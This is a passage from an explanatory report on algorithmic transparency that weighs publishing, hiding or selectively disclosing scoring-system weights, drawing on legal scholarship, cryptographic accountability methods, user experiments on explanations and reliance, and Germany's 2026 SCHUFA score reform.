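The case for secrecy also depends on how much a system achieves while its weights are secret. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the DWP model correctly flags about 2,300 requests for advances a year that are then rejected, less than 0.2 per cent of applications. The department paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or about £570 each. If the rejected requests were of average size, the model directly stopped payments of about £1.3 million a year. Its full value may be much greater,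 because the department says it helped to more than halve the estimated scale of this fraud, and it may deter some fraudsters from applying. But the department has not estimated how much of that value it would lose by publishing the weights.

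## The case for telling different people different things

An owner can also take a middle course by giving each audience a different amount of detail. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, turn this idea into a test of how much an owner should disclose, and to whom. Their 2019 article dealt with people who might game a score, while this one deals with owners and when to believe their claims that disclosure would do harm.

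### Owners who act for the public

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), knows more than the principal, and has its own interests. A householder who cannot tell good wiring from bad has this problem with an electrician. For Cofone and Strandburg, the public is the principal and the owner of a scoring system is the agent. This is easy to accept for a tax office, which uses its legal powers on the public's behalf. They extend it to private lenders, employers and landlords because these firms also have legal duties to the public, for example under anti-discrimination laws. They admit that people disagree about how far such duties go. But the test requires only that the owner suffers little of the harm from its mistakes and that outsiders cannot see how hard it tried to avoid them.

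Such an owner may design a poor score. It may spend too little on accuracy, or spend mainly on reducing the errors that get noticed. If a court releases a defendant who commits another crime, people will blame the court, but few will hear about a defendant it held needlessly. Police departments that bought PredPol, a program for predicting crimes, had reason to complain when it missed a crime but not when it raised a false alarm. Cofone and Strandburg cite findings that 99.4 to 99.9 per cent of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Automation does not remove the owner's discretion either. When Amazon developed software to screen job applications, the important decisions passed from recruiters to the people who chose the training data. The software was expected to make decisions more neutral, but the company trained it on past hiring data and it put women at a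 disadvantage.

The owner's interests also differ from the public's when somebody asks to see the design. Disclosure can bring complaints, lawsuits and the expense of a redesign, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The owner may not welcome even harmless responses to disclosure. If a benefits office publishes its criteria, for example, more people may work out how to qualify, which costs the office money. New York City has cited both gaming and trade secrets as reasons for not disclosing how its school admissions lottery works, although parents can do little to game a random number. Cofone and Strandburg want courts and regulators to treat such claims as "rebuttable rather than dispositive". Even an honest owner may exaggerate the danger of gaming, because gaming would hurt it and secrecy does it little harm.

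### Starting from the errors

The test starts with an error profile, which shows how often the system makes each type of mistake, overall and for different social groups. An owner can publish this profile without revealing any signals or weights, and Cofone and Strandburg would require this for any system whose decisions matter a great deal to society.

Imagine a city office that scores claims for housing benefit and investigates those above a threshold. Suppose that a full check of 20,000 claims, 5 per cent of them fraudulent, produces these figures:

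| Claimants | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 912 of 15,200 (6%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Born abroad | 798 of 3,800 (21%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| All | 1,710 of 19,000 (9%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |

(Cofone and Strandburg call a decision "positive" if it favours the person, so their "false positive" is a fraudulent claim that the office pays. The table avoids the term.)

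**Accurate scores.** If the office wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest claims and missed only 2 per cent of fraudulent ones, in both groups, there would be little sign of neglect and the public would have little need to inspect the design. The office would usually have little need for secrecy either, because accurate scores tend to be hard to game. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it will make few mistakes, and hardly anyone will fake such a record to get the job. Many applicants could fake devotion if it looked for only a single stint of ten hours, but the charity would make many mistakes with that test even if nobody faked anything.

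They allow for exceptions. For example, police may know that only members of a certain gang use a particular hideout. Being seen there is strong evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police know and moves. An owner who wants to keep an accurate score secret would therefore have to explain why disclosure would break the link between the score's inputs and what it predicts, and why the owner cannot build an equally accurate score that would survive disclosure. A private company may have a better argument from trade secrecy, since competitors would want to copy an accurate score.

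This step relies on the accuracy the owner measured while the rule was secret, and that accuracy may not hold once the rule is disclosed. The chatbot filter makes fairly few mistakes, but people trying to evade it can reword a message in seconds. Gangs and hackers look for links they can break, so the exception may be quite common in systems built to catch them.

**Inaccurate scores.** Now suppose the office wrongly flagged 40 per cent of honest claims and missed half of the fraudulent ones. Cofone and Strandburg would ask it to justify using the score. A rough method is sometimes good enough, such as for a first sift before a careful review. When it isn't, they favour extensive disclosure. Rivals would find little worth copying, and a claimant who changed her answers after reading the rule might well be avoiding a flag she didn't deserve.

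They go too far when they say that gaming "hardly matters" for such a score. Fraudsters have good reason to study a published rule, while honest claimants, who don't expect to be flagged, may never read it. A weak score can still find more fraud than random checks do, and publication could destroy that advantage. It is fair to ask the office whether the advantage is worth protecting, but the office should have the chance to answer.

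The score in the table is middling, which is where fears of gaming are most believable and neglect is hardest to detect. Even if the errors were balanced and equal across groups, Cofone and Strandburg would still want some check on whether the office had tried hard enough, especially because benefit claimants have little political influence. An office that objected to disclosure would have to explain why claimants would use the information to cheat more often than to correct mistakes.

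Errors that lean heavily in one direction call for a further explanation, and there may be a good one. Criminal courts are supposed to let ten guilty people go free rather than punish one innocent person, and refusing food stamps to a family that needs them is worse than giving them to a family that does not. But a lender may refuse many people who would have repaid simply because it loses much more money on a default than on a refusal. The direction of the errors also affects how plausible the owner's fear of gaming is. Cofone and Strandburg are suspicious when an office that already lets many fraudulent claims through demands secrecy to prevent more of them, because it evidently tolerates that kind of error. The fear is more plausible in an office that misses few frauds and flags many honest claimants, but more people there could also use disclosure to clear themselves.

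Whether the invented score leans towards leniency or harshness depends on how its errors are counted. It misses 27 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 9 per cent of honest ones, which looks lenient. But because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 19 to 1, it wrongly flags 1,710 people and misses only 270 frauds, which looks harsh. Cofone and Strandburg allow an error profile to use either numbers or percentages, so a regulator would have to choose one before inferring anything from the direction in which the score leans.

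**Differences between groups.** Honest claimants born abroad are three and a half times as likely to be flagged as those born in the country. Counting both kinds of mistake, the office gets 20.7 per cent of cases wrong for claimants born abroad, against 7.2 per cent for those born in the country. This is hard to see in the overall figures because people born in the country make four fifths of the claims. Cofone and Strandburg also look for differences in the kind of error, which can exist even when two groups have the same total. COMPAS, the reoffending score, made mistakes about equally often for black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly rated black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to.

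Either difference creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, particularly if the group that gets the worse decisions has less power to complain. The owner can rebut this presumption by explaining the difference. For example, there may be less data about the smaller group, and getting more may cost a great deal. Fraud may also be more common in one group, in which case even a carefully built score would usually flag more of that group's honest members. The housing office could not use the second explanation, because 5 per cent of claims are fraudulent in both groups.

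Suppose the office replies that its score does not use birthplace, and a regulator sends an auditor to inspect the weights. She finds that one signal, with a weight of 0.4, measures whether the claimant's name is spelled the same way on every document. Names transliterated from Arabic or Ukrainian are often spelled differently across documents. The office now has to replace the signal or justify it, even though the public has not seen the weight. The risk of people gaming that signal also matters less now, because the office will probably change it.

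An office might say that it does not know its error rates. Cofone and Strandburg would count that against it, and they suggest that regulators could ban a system until its designer supplies the figures. The office can still calculate what share of each group is flagged. Here the system flags 24.2 per cent of claimants born abroad and 9.2 per cent of the rest, which would be enough to raise the presumption. Error rates are harder to estimate than the table suggests. A thorough check of 1,000 random claims would find about ten frauds by people born abroad, so the estimate that the system misses 15 per cent of such frauds would be based on one or two cases.

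Cofone and Strandburg also say that publishing error profiles poses no threat of gaming, which is nearly right. A dishonest claimant born in the country would learn from the table that he had a 30 per cent chance of going undetected, and might be encouraged to try. But he could not use the table to improve his odds, and the risk of encouraging him seems worth accepting to find out that one honest immigrant in five is flagged.

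### What to disclose, and in what form

Cofone and Strandburg classify error rates and the share of each group that the system flags as low-risk disclosures. The owner should also explain how it calculated these figures and how well its data represent the people it scores. Facts that outsiders cannot manipulate, such as the goal the designers set for the system, are usually safe to disclose too.

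A system's owner can also tailor its disclosures to leave out whatever would help a cheat or a rival. It can describe its method in general terms, give statistics about its training data, release code with the sensitive lines removed, or explain what the system is for and how staff will check it as conditions change. Some of these disclosures are more useful than others. In a general description, the owner may promise "fairness" without letting anyone check whether the training data favoured one group. Redacted code mainly helps experts, who can follow how the program handles a claim.

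Disclosure can be partial, go through an intermediary such as an auditor, differ by audience, or come in stages, with each stage depending on what the previous one revealed. An owner can combine these forms. The housing office could publish the table for everyone and give a flagged claimant the reason for her flag and the readings that produced it. An auditor, bound by confidentiality, could see the weights and the threshold and run test claims through the system. If the auditor found a fault, the office could publish the fault and the repair without publishing the rest of the rule. Stages take time, however, and an audit that ends next year does little for a claimant who cannot pay her rent this month.

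Companies that rely on trade secrets could use other protections instead, such as patents, which give an inventor exclusive rights in return for disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg think secrecy suits scoring systems particularly badly. Most trade secrets last only until rivals take the product apart or invent the same thing themselves. But a scoring system's results are spread across thousands of people, and its owner may hold the only data from which anyone could rebuild it. The secret may therefore last much longer than the owner needs to recover its investment.

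Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge two weaknesses in splitting disclosure by audience. Information meant for one group can reach another, and intermediaries have interests of their own. An auditor may go easy on an owner who pays her, for example, so they advise considering who funds the work. They still regard public disclosure as the "gold standard" and turn to intermediaries mainly for details that would do harm if made public. They also concede that a secret score that people could game is sometimes the best society can manage, because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

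### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Neither an error table nor a published list of weights can assure a claimant that the office applied its rule to her, because an official might have picked her on a whim and blamed the software. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose a way for a system's owner to prove that it followed one fixed rule while keeping the rule secret. They call the goal procedural regularity. The owner must choose the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and apply it in every case. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the result, and no interested party may control any random choices.

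The method relies on two tools from cryptography. One is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner runs a file through a calculation that produces a short string of characters and an opening key, then publishes the string, which reveals nothing about the file. If the owner later releases the file and the key, anyone can confirm that they match the string, and the owner cannot feasibly find another file that matches. The key has to contain randomness, because otherwise an outsider could calculate the string for each of the 36 possible sets of weights in the chatbot filter and see which one matched.

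The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he did. If she were guessing, her chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she does so, he has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he has not learned which is red. Cryptographers can produce similar proofs about how a computer program ran.

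The housing office would combine the two tools as follows:

1. Before the year's claims arrive, it publishes a commitment to its rule, including the weights and the threshold.
2. For each claim, it publishes a commitment to the claimant's data and another to the verdict.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed verdict.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and confirm that they all refer to the same sealed rule.
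5. If a claimant sues, the court can order the office to open the envelopes and compare their contents with what it says it did.

Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the American diversity visa lottery, which offered 50,000 visas a year at the time. Some applicants suspected the government of choosing its favourites, and programming errors made the first results of the 2012 lottery wrong. Publishing the code would not have let anyone verify the results by repeating the draw, because the program drew new random numbers each time it ran. Publishing the list of applicants would have invaded their privacy. Kroll and colleagues suggest generating all the random numbers from one starting value, or seed, which officials could produce partly by drawing balls at a public ceremony. The housing office could select unflagged claims for random checks in the same way, so that no official could direct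 a check at a personal enemy.

A proof of this kind does not show that the rule is fair. If the office had secretly given a weight of 0.9 to being born abroad, every proof would still be valid, because the office would have applied the same bad rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues say that whether a rule is good policy is a separate matter. The proofs also would not reveal that a clerk had typed in the wrong income, since they start from whatever data the office sealed. Nor can they easily show that the office sealed only genuine cases. In the visa lottery, officials could have added invented applicants and given away any places those applicants won. Kroll and colleagues say that ruling this out takes further techniques.

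Besides proving that a secret rule is consistent, its owner can prove, for instance, that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proves that a secret model meets a chosen measure of fairness. The system produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It is much faster than running the model on each case inside a proof because it uses only the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. But somebody has to choose the measure, and a bad choice can give false comfort. The housing office could truthfully prove that switching a claimant's recorded birthplace never changes her score, because the score doesn't use birthplace, even though the spelling of her name would still count against her.

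Proofs are most useful where secrecy is unavoidable and people suspect favouritism. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to secret surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions, prove that those actions are consistent with one another, and jointly calculate overall statistics. Tests showed that this could run efficiently at the scale of the American federal courts. However, an owner has to build such tools into a system from the start, and they may not help a flagged claimant much. She learns that the office treated her like everyone else, but not why it flagged her or how she could respond. Most claimants would also have to trust experts to check the proofs for them.

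### What the three positions disagree about

Those who would publish the decision weights, those who would keep them secret and those who would tell different audiences different things disagree partly about values, such as how much undetected fraud to accept to protect an honest claimant's right to an explanation. They also make different predictions about five matters of fact.

Rudin and the tax agency that hid risk indicators from its inspectors disagree about whether people who see the weights make better judgments. Rudin expects a judge who can read the rule to notice what it leaves out. The agency expected inspectors who saw the indicators to chase them instead of the fraud. If the agency was right, even a system's operators should see less than its auditors.

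It is also unclear whether decision subjects accept a verdict more readily when they know the formula. Cofone and Strandburg assume that transparency builds decision subjects' trust, but a woman who learns that she missed a loan by one point because of a factor she thinks absurd may be angrier than one who got a polite refusal.

Secrecy loses its main justification if people rarely game a published score, or mostly respond to it by paying their bills on time. But if people quickly learn to fake the signals, owners have good reason to withhold at least those signals from the public.

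The case for disclosing a score's weights also depends on whether inspection finds faults that error rates don't show. The housing office's error table showed that something was wrong, but only someone who could see the signals found the cause. If inspectors with full access seldom found more than the error rates had already shown, owners could publish the rates and keep the weights private.

Finally, disclosure by audience works only if the auditors and regulators given restricted access have the skill to find faults, the independence to report them and the power to get them corrected. Otherwise, an owner could answer any complaint by pointing to its auditors, and the public would know no more than it did under secrecy.

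## Whether seeing the weights helps operators catch mistakes

A moderator who reviews the chatbot filter's flags should uphold the correct ones and overturn mistakes, such as the flag on the student who only asked how a famous virus spread. Rudin and the tax agency disagree about whether seeing the weights would help the moderator do this. Researchers have tested whether it helps members of the public, law students, fraud analysts and moderators.

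Experimental results are easy to confuse because some experiments measure stated trust, some measure reliance, and some measure accuracy (whether the final decisions are right). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to it.

### Apartment prices with the formula in view

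The most thorough test of visible weights is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model that added up weighted signals, much as the chatbot filter does.

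The first experiment divided 1,250 people at random into five groups. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. One group had no model. The other four saw a model's price, which came from a formula with either two signals or eight, and only half of these groups saw the weights. The shorter formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

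The two formulas were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment in the test. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one they guessed what price the model would give, saw its actual output, and then made their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The experimenters invented the twelfth, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The short formula priced it at

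$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, so a careful operator would estimate a value well below that price.

People who saw the short formula were better than the other groups at predicting the model's output (p < 0.001). But they followed the model no more closely on the ordinary apartments than people who had the eight-signal model and could not see its weights (p = 0.5), although they reported more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than the average participant.

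On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights did worse than people who could not, staying closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003). The gap was small, about $37,000 on a price of $1.5 million, as calculated from the published variance table. The result was less consistent for the eleventh apartment, a real one with two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and the short formula priced it at $1.19 million. People who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's price, but their estimates were further from the true price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one.

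The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were much the same. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p < 0.001), by about $7,000 on a price of $150,000. The difference in stated confidence was no longer significant. In both experiments, the group that saw all eight weights was the least able to predict the model's output for ordinary apartments and made the largest errors on them of any group with a model.

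### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes, information overload and anchoring. With so many numbers on the screen, people may not have noticed that the apartment was odd. In anchoring, a figure that someone already has in mind pulls later estimates towards it. A participant with the short formula could work out that the model would price the apartment at about $1.5 million, and her guess of the model's price stayed on the screen while she made her own estimate. Participants without the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price than the model gave and started from a more sensible figure.

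In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned anything about a model. They then saw its prices and could revise their own. This allowed the experimenters to calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.2. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the short formula and people who had the long one hidden from them. The harm from seeing the weights also disappeared, as people who saw them corrected the model's prices for the two odd apartments about as well as people who did not (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85).

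The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-signal model and dropped the step in which participants guessed its output. For two apartments, half of the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices if they saw the weights (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the warning, estimates improved and the weights made no significant difference.

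The harm returned without the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain it. Overload is consistent with the results, but the experimenters did not measure what people looked at, and the short formula contains only three numbers. People may have found the price more convincing because they could see where it came from. The warning told them which fact to reconsider, so it would have helped in that case too. The evidence that these remedies work is therefore stronger than the evidence about what caused the harm.

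*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Showing operators the weights belongs to the second group. The two changes that removed the harm in the apartment experiments were closer to the first, but both have drawbacks. Asking reviewers to judge each case before they see the score takes time. A warning requires software that can recognise an odd case, and someone trying to get a chatbot to produce malware will try to make her message look ordinary.

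An early version of the third experiment also bears on the tax agency's fear. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's, but they had already seen the formula at work on earlier apartments. People with the short formula made first estimates that were closer to the model's prices than other groups' were (p < 0.001), apparently because they had absorbed the weights. This is useful for ordinary apartments, but a reviewer who has learned to weigh cases the way the filter does is less likely to notice when it is wrong. An owner who wants an independent check may need to keep the weights from some reviewers, because hiding the score until they give a verdict would not be enough.

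Visible weights did help the experimenters. They chose the odd apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would value extra bathrooms far too highly. Their task was closer to an auditor's than an operator's, because they had time to look for failures and did not have to judge one case after another.

### Willingness to use a model

Operators can also make mistakes by ignoring a system that is usually right, a reluctance researchers call algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could see how it worked. The 280 online participants predicted how many bikes a rental service would hire out in a given hour and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They could get help from a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average.

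About half of the participants saw graphs of how the prediction changed with each of six signals, such as temperature and time of day. The model added up the effects of the signals, so the graphs gave the same information as a list of weights, except that an effect could follow a curve. The experimenters also varied how much control participants had over the predictions. Some had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, some could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, and others could change it as they liked.

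The graphs had little effect. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 per cent of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not (p = 0.72). Across all participants, the average error was 108.8 bikes with the graphs and 115.9 without them (p = 0.09). Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes had a larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent and lowering the average error from 128.3 to 109.5 bikes.

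The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs. Errors were lower with the graphs at every level of control, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect that small. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose. In any case, being willing to use a good model is different from noticing when it fails. Of the 68 participants who did better than the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so people can sometimes improve on a system's output if they are free to change it.

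Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding the weights until an operator asks for them, but did not test this. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had tried something similar with a program that rated the mood of people's own writing. One version gave only an overall rating, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before using the program, the 74 participants expected the coloured version to be more accurate, but afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use. In a second study, six of the 12 students saw the colours only after they had finished writing and pressed a button.

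Springer and Whittaker concluded that designers should start with a simple display and let users ask for more. They did not test whether this helps anyone catch errors. Some of the preference for less detail also came from a misunderstanding. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain version thought it took the whole text into account, but both versions added up the same scores for single words. The filter's owner can reasonably show weights on request to reduce clutter, but nobody has shown that this makes reviewers more accurate.

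### Misleading explanations

Owners often show staff an explanation instead of the rule. Rudin objected that the two sometimes give different verdicts. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can mislead even if it matches every verdict the model gives. Suppose a rule flags people whenever signal B, which no court should consider, is zero or more. If an acceptable signal, A, always has the same value as B, then the explanation "the rule flags people when A is zero or more" matches every verdict but omits the only signal the rule uses. Two real signals seldom match this closely, but several together can often stand in for race or sex.

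One study used records of about 32,000 American defendants to build a rule for predicting who would flee or commit another crime while on bail. The researchers deliberately made the rule objectionable. For example, it classed black men who did not pay rent as risky. They then produced three explanations of the rule, each of which agreed with it in at least 97 per cent of cases. Forty-one law students, whom the researchers treated as domain experts, each saw either the rule or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

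| What the students saw | Said they would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real rule, which used race and sex | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race, sex and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation that left out all of these | 70% |
| An explanation that left out race and sex but included relevant criminal history | 88% |

The criminal history consisted of earlier time in jail and missed court dates, which students had named in a survey as the facts a bail model most ought to use. The real rule used neither. The experimenters had warned every student that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but most still trusted the model after reading a misleading explanation.

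With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but a gap between one in ten and nearly nine in ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports Rudin's view that people should see the rule itself, and it gives an owner a reason to let staff question an explanation. Six other students could ask the software how the model treated particular groups, such as defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

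However, the study measured the students' stated trust in a whole model. They did not decide any bail cases, so the study does not show that seeing the rule would have helped them spot a wrong prediction about one defendant. The fault was also easy to find, because the rule mentioned race by name. Many readers would overlook a signal like the housing office's check on the spelling of names, unless they also had the error rates for claimants born abroad.

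### Fraud analysts and moderators

A few experiments have used people who review cases for a living. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?* The analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer, whose software had scored each payment, and judged those whose risk was neither clearly high nor clearly low. They were right in 62 per cent of cases when they saw only the payment details, and in 51 per cent when they also saw the score. When they saw the score with an explanation, they were right in between 57 and 60 per cent of cases, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

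A second study of the same analysts led to a different conclusion. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) objected that half of the payments in the first study were fraudulent, when the true share among payments under review was 15 per cent. They used the true share, included 500 payments in each condition and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work.

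Like the Durham Police model, the retailer's was a random forest with no single list of weights. Each explanation instead showed the six signals that had most affected that payment's score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Three common methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) calculated these effects. The analysts also saw explanations listing randomly chosen signals, as a kind of placebo.

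| What the analysts saw | Sure of their decision | Seconds per case | Decisions correct | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 12% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 24% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 27% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Details, score and LIME | 36% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
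| Details, score and random signals | Similar to score alone | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down and made them more confident in their decisions, but no more accurate. Despite their greater confidence, they passed on about as many doubtful cases as before. They reported less confidence when the signals were random, which suggests that they could tell a sensible explanation from a poor one, but their decisions were about as good with either.

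The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of analysts' performance here, because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues relied mainly on a measure of lost revenue, in which a missed fraud cost three times the value of the payment and a blocked honest sale cost 0.8 times its value. Explanations made no significant difference by this measure either.

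The last column is more worrying, because analysts caught about half of the frauds with the score alone but about two fifths with any of the explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, but with a fraud rate of 15 per cent each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the study could easily have missed a real decline. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

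Explanations helped content moderators, but only in speed. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators from Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the general policy rule the post had supposedly broken, and a third had the relevant words highlighted in colour, with labels such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison". The general rule had no effect on speed. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4 per cent, and 84 per cent of the moderators preferred them.

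Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy. That includes the tenth of posts that broke no rule and the tenth that broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The moderators became neither noticeably worse nor better at overturning mistaken flags. The conditions were also favourable, since most of the explanations came from a dataset that people had annotated. The best software available for producing them was too unreliable.

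The finding about the general rule is relevant to the reason codes that many systems give, such as "text resembles known requests for malicious software", which are similar to quoting the policy. When the Snapchat moderators saw explanations of this kind, 80 per cent said they looked at them only when in doubt and 12 per cent ignored them. Highlighting the phrase that triggered the first detector would give a reviewer something to check against the message, which a weight of 0.5 does not.

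### Results across studies

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) combines results from many experiments with explainable AI (XAI). On average, people performed better with an AI system that explained its output than with no system. But adding explanations to the AI's output improved performance only slightly, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller.

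Some of the more enthusiastic claims about explanations result from the choice of comparison. If one group gets a score with an explanation and the other gets neither, the explanation gets credit for the score's effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of a study in which five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerous drops in oxygen when they had an AI system with explanations. The study did not test the system without the explanations. In the fraud experiment, the same kind of comparison would have made explanations appear to raise accuracy by four to seven percentage points, even though the score alone did just as well.

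These averages concern performance. People also tend to report more trust in systems that provide explanations, though several other things influence trust too. The explanations made the fraud analysts more confident and improved their opinion of the information they had, so an owner who surveyed the analysts might have judged the explanations a success.

One recent result is more encouraging for disclosure. In the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system. Those who first received an explanation of the system's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively. An operator might therefore benefit from learning how a system works during training, even if seeing the weights for every case does not help. This would be most useful where staff decide which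 cases to leave to the software, unlike moderators who have to rule on every flag.

### Lay participants and trained reviewers

The direct evidence on seeing a system's actual rule comes from studies of online workers and law students. The fraud analysts saw estimates of what had affected a single score, and the moderators saw highlighted words, but neither group saw decision weights. How well the results of the apartment experiments apply to a moderation team therefore depends on how closely the participants resemble moderators.

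Online workers were paid a flat $1 to $2.50 to judge a dozen or so apartments, so they had little reason to study each one. A trained reviewer knows what a normal case looks like, so she may notice an unusual detail without a warning. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong explanations appeared to change untrained workers' minds about whether a post was hateful, while professionals in their own study showed no significant loss of accuracy when the explanation was wrong. But a professional may handle hundreds of cases a day under pressure to be quick, and extra numbers on the screen could do more harm in those conditions.

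The lack of benefit among lay participants probably carries over to professionals, who did not become more accurate with explanations either. The size of the harm is less certain to carry over, and it was only a few per cent of the price even among laypeople. Most of these experiments are several years old and used models that scored apartments, payments or bike rentals. They did not involve staff checking the work of an AI agent, where a single case may be thousands of lines long and the reviewer may have no quick way to form her own opinion.

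The two fraud studies reached different conclusions with the same three analysts, so an owner should be cautious about relying on results from other workplaces, and can run its own test. The owner of the chatbot filter could add messages known to be harmless to the queue of flags, show the weights to half of the reviewers, and count how many of these wrong flags each half overturns. If reviewers normally overturn 80 per cent, each half would need to judge about 290 wrong flags to give the owner a good chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent.

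The owner could use the same method to test whether reviewers do better if they read each message and give a verdict before seeing the score. This procedure might lose much of the time that the score saves, since the fraud analysts took 79 seconds a case without a score and 51 with one. The owner might therefore reserve it for unusual messages and for flags close to the threshold, such as the one at 0.61.

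## Whether a published formula satisfies the people it scores

The participants in those experiments were judging other people's apartments, payments and posts. People may see a formula differently when it has marked them down. Germany has had a large test of this since 17 March 2026, when the credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a new standard score and published the points behind it.

Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a PwC Legal client briefing, that SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people and that few financial transactions in Germany go ahead without an enquiry to it. In April 2022 the company disclosed which factors it used but kept the formula secret. Its official reason, according to the website Basic Thinking, was to prevent manipulation. SCHUFA later released a simulator that covered seven of 17 factors and gave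 users an imaginary score instead of their own. Veale had mentioned a SCHUFA points table in 2017, but most of the weights were secret in 2022.

Banks, shops and phone companies also used separate scores for their own industries, which did not match the general score that consumers had been able to get from SCHUFA since 2008.

The new score replaces about 250 data points with twelve criteria. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the old total at about 100, presumably because he counts differently. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks" and says that customers and companies now see the same figure, so people can talk to their bank on an equal footing. It also says that its old scores dated from 2016 and that small loans and comparison websites have since become more common. Huertas reports that, according to commentators, European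 court rulings had left the company little choice. SCHUFA published the points despite the worry about manipulation, but it redesigned the formula first.

### Adding up a score

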